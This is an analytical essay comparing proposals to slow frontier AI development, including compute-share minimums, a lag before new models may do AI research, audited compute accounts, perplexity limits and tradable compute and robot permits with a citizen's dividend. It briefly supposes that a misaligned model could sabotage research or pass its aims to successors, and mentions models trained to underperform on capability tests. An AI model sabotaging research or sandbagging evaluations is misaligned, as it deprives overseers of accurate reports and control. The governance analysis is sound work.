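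Publishing too much would make the research worse, because safety researchers might avoid experimenting on their company's best systems for fear of exposing them. Companies could therefore withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask the auditors for further exceptions. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise towards 25 per cent once the arrangement seemed to be producing almost exclusively safety research.

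Third-party auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. The government would also measure the capabilities of models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums accordingly. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Companies might train their models to underperform on such tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating.

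### Why a share limit is not a fixed ceiling

Under the 70 and 25 per cent minimums, a firm with computing power equal to 1 million H100 chips would have to use 700,000 H100-equivalents for customers and 250,000 for published safety research. It could use the remaining 50,000 for capability research. For scale, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s suitable for frontier work.

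Even 50,000 H100s could pass MIRI's proposed ceiling for a single training run in about 11 hours, and California's threshold for a frontier model in about 47 days. This assumes they run at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2.1 × 10^24 operations a day.

If the firm's stock doubles to 2 million, a fixed share limit also doubles its allowance for capability research, to 100,000. To keep the allowance at 50,000, the regulator would have to raise the combined minimums from 95 to 97.5 per cent, or replace the percentage with an absolute maximum. Adjusting the shares by measured capability might have a similar effect, but the regulator would be reacting to progress that had already happened.

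The rule would still constrain companies, whether they tried to increase training compute by buying chips or by moving chips from other work. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that even if chip stocks grow more slowly, companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training. The minimums would prevent that shift. They would also make expansion expensive, because a company that wanted one more chip for capability research would have to buy 20, using 14 for customers and 5 for safety.

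Lifland and colleagues themselves object that a constant share would cause most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. They would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research. Ideally, they would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and require it to stay below a limit, perhaps a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then earn permission to advance by making its systems safer. But nobody has a reliable way to measure that risk, and a government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute share is the same for every company and easier to check.

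### A lag before new models may do AI research

Lifland and colleagues offer an alternative to the compute minimums and recommend choosing one or the other. Under the alternative, companies could use an AI system to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models to the public.

Under this rule, a model that finished training in January could not help build its successor until October. The restriction becomes tighter as progress speeds up. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every six months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a third as long as the newest model can. If it doubles every two months, the older model is limited to tasks less than a twentieth as long. The lag might therefore appeal to people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development, since they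 would expect it to restrict companies only slightly.

The lag slows research mostly at higher levels of capability, so it addresses the AI Futures Project's worries better than a constant share does. It also delays when a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could sabotage research or pass on its aims to the next model. The public would get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research, so outsiders would have more time to respond to its abilities.

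The drawback is that auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. For example, answering a programmer's question about a database might or might not count. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but they would give companies more ways to relabel forbidden work.

### Keeping accounts of compute

All these rules depend on someone outside the company knowing how its chips are used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this is true even of the lag, because a company could otherwise run a forbidden model on unmonitored compute. He proposes starting with regular, audited disclosures before any limit applies.

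A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how the accounts would work. A company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, any further jobs that the work started, and any AI agent that launched it. For jobs that serve customers, it would show the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results fed into later training. It would include transcripts unless the customer's terms prevented the company from keeping them.

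The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify the work with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count any job that makes AI more capable as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot give a precise definition, but think an imprecise boundary is tolerable as long as work classified as harmless cannot add much to capabilities.

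Each company would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, giving the share of compute in each category, how it estimated those shares and the likely error. The report would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random and weighted by compute. An independent auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen propose first including it in the safety framework that California already requires, then moving it to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, so that executives have a personal reason to check the figures.

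The table shows their illustration of a company before and after a reallocation.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If customer service that feeds into training counts as capability work, a 20 per cent cap would cut capability work from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. The firm with 1 million H100-equivalents would go from using 660,000 of them for this work to 200,000. If its stock later grew to 3.3 times its original size, it could do as much capability research as before without exceeding the cap.

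Larsen and Dean's (2026) summary of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* estimates that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement driven by automated research. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish something more durable, such as an international agreement. The estimate depends on uncertain forecasts of how quickly AI will automate research and how much that will speed up progress.

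Companies would have strong reasons to hide or mislabel capability research, and Dean and Larsen do not think the basic accounting scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They claim that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent despite these incentives. Nobody has tested this on a company trying to evade a binding limit. How much the error matters depends on whether it is 6 per cent of all compute or of the reported figure. If it is 6 per cent of all compute, a firm that reported 20 per cent for capability work might be using 26 per cent, and one that reported 5 per cent might be using 11 per cent, more than twice its allowance. If it is 6 per cent of the reported figure, it would be negligible. Audits may therefore be good enough for a loose limit before they are good enough for the strict one that Lifland and colleagues described in August.

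### Slower development and wider use

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that companies could stop building more powerful models and still let people use the ones they have. A minimum share of compute for external inference might slow development and also widen use, because chips that leave research would have to go to customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of the company's compute that goes to serving customers rises from about a fifth to about half.

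Whether it does depends partly on demand. Suppose customers currently use 210,000 of the firm's 1 million H100-equivalents. To reach 700,000, the firm would have to sell more than three times as much computation. It might cut prices and attract people who could not afford the service before. It might also sell its existing customers slower, more elaborate answers that each use more compute, which would not require more users.

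The effect of the rule also depends on whether shares are measured against all of a company's compute or only the compute in use. If they are measured against all of it, a company with 7 per cent of its chips idle cannot meet minimums of 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety, because the three figures add up to 102. If only compute in use counts, the company could keep serving its existing customers with 210,000 H100-equivalents, use 75,000 for safety and 15,000 for capability research, and switch off the other 700,000. It would then comply without serving anyone new. Most companies would probably look for new customers first, because leaving so many chips idle is expensive, but the rule would not require them to.

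The minimum might also lower prices, but the company would still decide whom to serve. It could meet the requirement by selling everything to banks and large software firms. By Tinbergen's rule, a government that also wanted schools, small businesses or poorer countries to benefit would need a second instrument, such as a subsidy or reserved capacity.

### Common limits on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. These limits would apply to how capable a model has become, regardless of the share of its developer's chips used to build it.

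Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity of a passage of N tokens is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its log-perplexity is 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5. This means its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of zero.

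Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's internal code. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot specify |

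He fears a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. AI systems might make such discoveries as soon as 2027, much as they recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. Going beyond the first limit might require a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as a basis for limits, because it falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger model with the same compute. Developers can track both measures during pretraining, so they can stop before they reach a limit.

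Pachocki acknowledges several problems with perplexity. Laboratories use different training and test data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular useful or dangerous task. It also has an unknown floor, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and small improvements near that floor may bring large gains in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also attributes the objection about comparability to Microsoft's AI chief.

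His most serious concession is that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although later training had greatly improved the newer model. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that period. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover that progress, but he has not specified them.

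He also has not specified where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Rosario (2026) observed in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator choosing a safe perplexity would know about as little as MIRI did when it chose a safe amount of compute.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry converging on the view that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can do it alone. But Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public response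 from other laboratories as of 23 November. American competition law is another obstacle. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a pact as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A limit that Congress imposed on every company would avoid much of this legal risk.

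### The Institute for Progress's conditions

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that works on innovation policy, takes the risks of automated AI research seriously but does not think they justify a slowdown yet. It would first have experts specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and at what threshold. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from those activities to safety research, stronger public defences or wider use of existing AI. This resembles the AI Futures Project's reallocation, but it would start only after a company passed a threshold.

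IFP sets five conditions for any policy in this area. It should:

- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if automated research turns out not to be dangerous;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

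The 70 and 25 per cent minimums meet the second condition well but the first poorly, because they restrict all capability research, including work with no connection to weapons or loss of control. They would also restrict companies needlessly if the danger proved imaginary. The lag does better here because it would restrict companies less if research automation turned out to matter little. Audited compute accounts without a limit would be the least burdensome, but IFP opposes making even these mandatory. It wants companies to publish breakdowns of their compute voluntarily and would reserve mandates for information about managing risk.

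Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its recent models have put AI on a faster trend, but IFP says independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also warns that fully automating AI research might only maintain the current rate of progress, that data shortages might slow it, and that delay could postpone economic growth and new treatments for disease. Fist, Khan and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, where they say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments implement it badly. They still want preparation to start now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

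This disagreement is partly about when to act. Waiting for a threshold spares companies a slowdown that may prove unnecessary, but officials have to recognise when AI has reached it. Lifland and colleagues worry that a government waiting for the Automated Coder stage might change its mind about acting, or agree that the stage had arrived only after AI had passed more dangerous ones. They propose starting with a moderate limit now, which would give auditors practice. IFP would instead use the time before the threshold to develop guidelines and verification technology.

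### Whether domestic limits would help China

The most common objection to slowing American companies is that Chinese companies would carry on. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". IFP warns that domestic enforcement alone might put American companies at a disadvantage.

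Lifland and colleagues reply that the lead gives the United States time to slow down, and that it could speed up again if China came too close. China might also adopt limits of its own. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, while MIRI estimates about six months. The one-year estimate is longer than the current gap because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies now distill American models and use methods that American researchers discovered, and spies may also steal the models themselves.

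ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. The calculation starts from an IFP estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Copying from American models closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

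The size of the limit would greatly affect the American lead over China. As a rough guide, suppose the lead that compute provides varies with the logarithm of the compute ratio, and that companies in both countries now spend 66 per cent of their compute on capability research. If the American share fell to 20 per cent while the Chinese share stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese research compute would drop from 16 to about 5, and the lead from 13 months to about seven. At 5 per cent, the ratio would be only 1.2 and the lead would eventually shrink to about one month. These figures leave out copying, which would reduce the lead further but would also become less valuable as American progress slowed. On these estimates, the United States could probably sustain Dean and Larsen's 20 per cent limit for some time, but the August proposal's 5 per cent only temporarily, unless China also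 slowed down.

Security could strengthen or weaken the case for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so racing ahead might deliver superhuman AI to China soon after the United States built it. Slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the American lead. But if companies stop most copying, China will depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown will hold it back less. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99 per cent, though ChinaTalk reports that the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

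## Tradable compute permits and the citizen's dividend

A minimum share for customers controls how a company divides its chips but not how many it buys. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits the total compute used by all companies and issues permits that add up to that limit. Companies then buy and sell the permits, which determines how much each can use. The method comes from pollution control. In 2005 the European Union launched the world's largest carbon market, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit.

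Three proposals would apply tradable permits to AI, for different reasons. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, wants to reward developers for safety. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to save energy and help smaller firms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, sets out Plan A, in which governments slow the spread of robots and chips and pay the permit revenue to their citizens.

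### How a permit scheme works

Suppose a government wants developers to use no more than 10 units of training compute in a year. It issues 10 permits and requires developers to hand in one for each unit they use.

The government can auction the permits or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi describe two common rules for free allocation. Under grandfathering, each company gets a fraction of what it used in the past. Under benchmarking, it gets an amount based on its current output and an efficiency standard. Carbon markets in the EU, China, California and South Korea give companies free permits to keep them from moving to places with laxer rules.

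The scarcity rent goes to whoever receives the permits first. If there are 10 permits and each sells for $6 million, auctioning them brings the treasury $60 million, while giving them away hands the same sum to the companies. Customers may pay the same price either way, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the $6 million it could have earned by selling it.

Companies can then trade their permits. Suppose two companies have five permits each, and each permit covers one unit of compute. The first could earn $9 million from a sixth unit, while the second earns $4 million from its fifth. If the second sells a permit to the first for $6 million, the buyer gains $3 million and the seller gains $2 million. Total compute stays at 10 units, and the regulator does not need to know which use is more valuable. But like any yearly limit on total compute, the permits would not stop a rich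 company from putting all 10 units into one training run, so a government that fears large runs would also need to limit the compute used in each run.

Many schemes let companies save unused permits for later, which is called banking. Under a cap of 10 units a year, companies that save two permits this year can use 12 units of compute next year. Banking does little harm in a carbon market, because the climate responds mainly to total emissions over decades. Timing matters more in AI, because algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient every year, as MIRI assumes, a permit saved for two years would allow nine times as much effective compute. A regulator could prevent this by making permits expire, or by cutting the compute each permit allows by two-thirds for every year that a company holds it.

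Finally, the regulator has to check that firms comply. Christoph proposes random audits with escalating penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty must be. If a permit costs $6 million and audits catch one violation in five, the fine must exceed $30 million for cheating to lose money on average. Fines work less well if a single illegal training run could cause a catastrophe, because the regulator would collect them only after the harm was done.

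Christoph recounts that regulators of Europe's carbon market issued too many permits at first, the price crashed and critics declared the experiment dead. Regulators fixed this by tightening the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Other climate policies were also cutting emissions during those years, so not all of the fall is due to the cap.

Regulators might have less time to calibrate a market for AI compute than they had for carbon. Christoph thinks governments have two to three years to establish a framework, and acknowledges that carbon markets took years to calibrate. Mistakes are also harder to reverse with AI. A regulator that allows too much carbon dioxide one year can issue fewer permits the next, but if it allows too many frontier training runs, the extra models will still exist after it tightens the cap.

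### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's regulator would cap the total compute available for "high-stakes" training runs, which it would define by compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would not charge every developer the same number of permits for the same amount of compute. Instead,

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier.

Independent evaluations would inform the multiplier. A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would get a low multiplier and so need fewer permits. Christoph compares this to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. He gives no figures for the multiplier, so those below are only illustrations.

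Ten permits allow 10 units of compute if every firm has a multiplier of 1. If every firm then improves its safeguards and earns a multiplier of 0.5, the same permits allow 20 units. Rewarding safety has therefore raised the cap on total compute, although the regulator has issued no extra permits.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the ceiling is for. If the risk from each unit of compute has halved, 20 units carry the same total risk as 10 did before, and the scheme has capped risk rather than compute. Many people would prefer that. But if the evaluators were too generous and the true risk per unit fell only to 0.8, total risk would rise from 10 to 16. Scholefield and colleagues found that safety testing is still immature, and permits would give developers a new reason to press for good scores. At $6 million a permit, a developer using four units of compute would save $12 million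 by lowering its multiplier from 1 to 0.5. Anyone who wants slower progress for its own sake would also be disappointed by the scheme.

A regulator that wants to keep the ceiling at 10 units could issue fewer permits as the average multiplier falls. With every firm at 0.5, it would issue five. But it would have to forecast the scores before the year begins. Ruling out multipliers below 1 would be simpler. The safest developers would hand in one permit per unit and everyone else would hand in more, so compute could never exceed 10 units. However, a developer already at 1 would gain nothing by improving further.

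Christoph also worries that developers would split up their work to stay below the threshold for high-stakes runs. They would have a stronger incentive to do this than under the reporting laws in Europe and California, because exceeding the threshold would cost them millions of dollars in permits in addition to the paperwork.

Christoph proposes spending the auction revenue on audit capacity, evaluation infrastructure and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. He has in mind middle powers and emerging economies in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which now depend on a few countries for chips and cloud services. He does not say who would run the auctions or how much of the money would go abroad. If national governments ran them, most of the revenue would go to the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and those governments would have to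 agree to give some of it away. Paying for auditors would also help poorer countries influence AI governance more than it would help them build AI, because a country could learn to inspect frontier models without having the chips to train one.

### Why a treasury may prefer a different cap

Auction revenue depends on how many permits the government sells, because scarcer permits fetch higher prices. Suppose the price P falls by one for each extra permit:

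P = 12 − Q,

where Q is the number of permits. Revenue is P × Q.

| Permits issued | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |

At 12 permits, everyone who wants one can have one, so the permits are worthless. Similar over-allocation caused the price to collapse in Europe's carbon market. Tightening the cap from 12 to 6 raises both safety and revenue, so the treasury and the safety regulator can agree on it. Below 6, the higher price no longer makes up for the smaller number sold. If safety requires a cap of 3, the treasury collects a quarter less than the maximum of 36.

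A treasury in that position has a reason to argue for a looser cap. It might do so in good faith, since nobody knows exactly how demand responds to price or which cap is safe. The desire for revenue can also make a cap too tight. If 8 units were safe, a government that wanted money would still prefer to issue only 6 permits, which would hold back useful work.

Governments could reduce the temptation to set the cap for revenue by giving control of it to a body that has no use for the money. Under Tinbergen's rule, a treasury that needed more money would add a levy instead of changing the cap. Giving permits away would remove the treasury's interest, but the companies that received them would then have the same interest in a profitable cap.

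### Allowances for efficient inference

Bornstein and Bedi are more concerned about the expense of AI models than their danger. They argue that the race to build larger models has priced out academics and smaller firms and increased pollution. They estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day.

Their cap covers only inference for customers, because they fear that capping all compute would be unrealistic and harm research. This makes the scheme almost the reverse of the AI Futures Project's minimum share for external inference. Permits would make it more expensive to serve customers but not to train models, so a company might move some chips from serving customers to training.

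Each year, a company would receive free allowances according to the formula

A = O × B × C.

A is the number of allowances and O is the company's output in FLOP. B is the benchmark, the energy that a reasonably efficient company uses per operation. (Bornstein and Bedi express it in watts per FLOP, although watts measure a rate of energy use rather than an amount.) C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which a regulator could raise for companies that use clean energy and lower for those that break the rules or abuse a monopoly.

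The number of operations that a company can perform with its allowances is

F = A ÷ E,

where E is the energy it actually uses per operation. Take two companies with an output of 100 each, a benchmark of 1 and an assistance factor of 1. Both receive 100 allowances. The more efficient one uses 0.8 units of energy per operation, so it needs only 80 allowances and can sell 20. The other uses 1.25 units per operation. It needs 125 allowances and has to buy 25, but only 20 are for sale. One of them has to become more efficient or do less.

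The scheme limits energy per operation more than it limits compute, because if both companies double their output, the formula doubles their allowances. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, in which efficient firms earn credits and total pollution can keep rising as the industry grows. Their own scheme looks more like a credit programme in this respect.

They nevertheless offer a proof that companies would use less compute. In their model, a company that uses x operations suffers a loss of 1/x^k from imperfect performance, where k describes how quickly more compute improves the model. It also pays a cost of a per operation. The company picks the x that makes the sum of the two as small as possible:

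x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)).

With permits, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b. The cost of an operation is now a + b, so

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 operations to about 7.1.

The algebra is right, but the result holds only if b is greater than zero. Bornstein and Bedi take the price as given instead of deriving it from supply and demand. If a regulator issues more allowances than companies need, the price falls to zero and the two formulas become the same.

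Their model also covers only one year, but the allocation formula links one year to the next. If regulators base free allowances on average output over two years, as in the EU's carbon market, an extra operation today raises the company's allowances in each of the following two years. For a company at the benchmark, the two increases together cover about one operation. The company therefore gets back most of what it paid for the extra operation and has little reason to do fewer. It still has good reason to use less energy per operation, which may be enough if the main concern is pollution.

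The benefit to smaller firms is also doubtful. Only companies above a compute threshold would take part, so a university laboratory or a very small start-up would have no allowances to sell. Large companies are not necessarily wasteful either. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has reduced its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A regulator could give small participants a higher assistance factor, but this would subsidise them for being small.

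Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity encourages innovation, because it developed cheaper methods of training and inference after American export controls limited its access to the best chips. This is worrying for a government that relies on a ceiling like MIRI's, since a high permit price might also speed up the algorithmic progress that weakens the ceiling.

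### Plan A's caps on chips and robots

Plan A is written as a story about the years to 2040. In 2029, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than race to build it. The AI Futures Project recommends this agreement rather than forecasting it, but says that the effects it describes are predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they normally would. A day after the release, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

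*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* summarizes a plan, told as a story, in which AI and robots become so productive that governments limit how fast they spread. Participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and let their total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies want far more than that, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds for a citizen's dividend.

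The three designs differ in most of their settings.

| | Risk-weighted permits | Efficiency allowances | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity that needs a permit | Large training runs | Serving customers | Producing chips and robots |
| Limit on the total | A cap that low risk scores loosen | Company output times a benchmark | Fourfold growth a year |
| First allocation | Auction | Free | Auction |
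| Who gets the scarcity rent | Partly countries that lack auditors | Companies | Citizens |

A limit of fourfold growth a year is generous. It allows doubling every six months, the pace at which the compute behind leading AI systems has grown since the early 2010s. The limit matters in the story because robots that build more robots could otherwise multiply even faster. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, instead give one doubling a year. They may mean the economy rather than the hardware, since output in the story grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s. Over three years, fourfold growth would multiply the stock by 64, compared with 8 for annual doubling.

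Neither rate would do much to prevent the creation of superintelligence, and Plan A relies on other instruments for that. Governments track chips and monitor data centres to find secret projects. They restrict new training runs, and in the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts at nearly everything, they almost completely stop the development of more capable systems. Rodriguez and Cox say this pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had worked out how to keep more powerful systems under control. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, as saying "we're not exactly de-growthers". The economy can keep growing because companies continue to build data centres and robots that run AI of the permitted level.

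Companies must also publish their AI research. This should make racing for secret discoveries less profitable and help companies in other countries catch up. To deter cheating, the United States and China arrange their data centres so that each could destroy the other's if the agreement broke down.

This division of labour follows Tinbergen's rule fairly closely. Since the pause limits capabilities, governments can set the hardware cap according to how much economic change people can cope with. But the pause and the cap are not completely independent. If the number of chips grew fourfold each year, the world would have 64 times as many after a three-year pause. If the agreement then collapsed, competitors could turn all of them to AI research at once, and progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused. Researchers would also know more about controlling AI by then, so it is unclear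 whether the overall danger would be greater. The possibility of such rapid progress is still a reason to set a lower hardware cap than the economy alone would require.

Permits might eventually extend to home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government could not secretly recruit 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers for an AI project. But Plan A suggests that if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, consumer chips could be put under cap-and-trade, redesigned to be useless for training, or both.

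The monitoring threatens privacy, and permit prices do not reflect this. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read almost anything people asked an AI. According to the essay, Plan A guarantees privacy on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, partially protects it on another 100 million, and leaves up to 100 billion with no protection. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of compute were private.

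### Whether permits could pay for the dividend

Plan A's dividend is $45,000 in 2032. The United States will have roughly 350 million people by then, so paying everyone would cost about $15.75 trillion, more than half of US GDP in 2025. Paying only the roughly 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion.

Robot permits could cover most or all of this. At $200,000 each, 80 million permits would raise $16 trillion if the government sold all of them in 2032, either because the cap refers to one year's production or because owners must renew their permits annually. If 80 million is instead the total number of robots and permits are permanent, the government could sell only the 60 million added since 2031, for $12 trillion. That would pay for a dividend to adults but leave a $3.75 trillion gap if children also received it.

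Compute permits could fill the gap. Fourfold growth to 5 billion H100-equivalents would add 3.75 billion new ones, so the permit for each would have to bring in $1,000. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If the price of computation continues to halve every two to two and a half years, the same computing power will cost about $2,800 to $4,500 in 2032. The permit would add roughly 20 to 40 per cent to that, which seems plausible if demand is as strong as it is in the story.

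The dividend is therefore affordable on the plan's own figures, but those figures depend on each other. Companies would pay $200,000 for a robot permit only if the robot earned at least that much more than it cost to build and run. They would also know that the government was about to issue many more permits. If permits are permanent, the government could sell 240 million in 2033, and each robot would face far more competition. Revenue would keep pace with an economy growing 80 per cent a year if the permit price stayed above about $90,000.

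Later figures are harder to assess. The description of an interview with two of the plan's authors on the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* mentions a dividend of $1 million a year that rises to $10 million by 2040. If the $45,000 dividend of 2032 grew at 80 per cent a year, it would reach about $5 million in 2040. To reach $10 million, it would have to take up twice as large a share of the economy as in 2032. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan quoted a footnote in which world output grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, and pointed out that this cannot be right. The rest of the footnote makes clear that the intended figure is about 200 times.

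A dividend also gives every citizen an interest in the permit revenue. In the earlier example, tightening the cap from 6 permits to 3 reduced revenue by a quarter. The same drop would cut a $45,000 dividend by more than $11,000 a year. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans in the story still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so most families would have little else to live on. Politicians would therefore find it hard to tighten the cap after a safety scare. They would find it just as hard to loosen it too far or abolish it, because the permits would lose their scarcity value and the dividend its funding. The government could avoid both problems by fixing the dividend in law and making up any shortfall from taxes.

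### Income without ownership

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines what happens to inequality if AI can do all essential work. It divides the economy into physical capital, human thinking and AI software. Once software can replace human thinking, the machines it runs on and operates become the scarce input. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of chips, robots and other physical capital.

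Far fewer people own capital than earn wages. Growiec and colleagues cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything.

A tax on capital that pays for a basic income would spread the income but leave ownership as unequal as before. In an economy of two people, one might own all the robots and earn 100 from them while the other owns nothing. If the government takes half of the 100 and divides it equally, the owner ends up with 75 and the other person with 25. In the model used by Growiec and colleagues, such a tax cuts the variance of incomes, a standard measure of how spread out they are, to a quarter of its pre-tax level.

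Auctioned permits with a dividend resemble this arrangement because, in both, robot owners pay the state but keep their robots, and the state pays everyone equally. Growiec and colleagues include state-issued permits for compute and robots among the policies they survey.

Permits and taxes differ in two ways. If robots turn out to be more profitable than expected, a fixed tax of $200,000 per robot would let companies build more than 80 million, while permits would hold the number at 80 million and raise more money. Permits are therefore better when the quantity itself matters, as it does for a safety cap. But if only new robots need a permit, people who already own robots pay nothing and benefit from the shortage, whereas a yearly tax would apply to them too.

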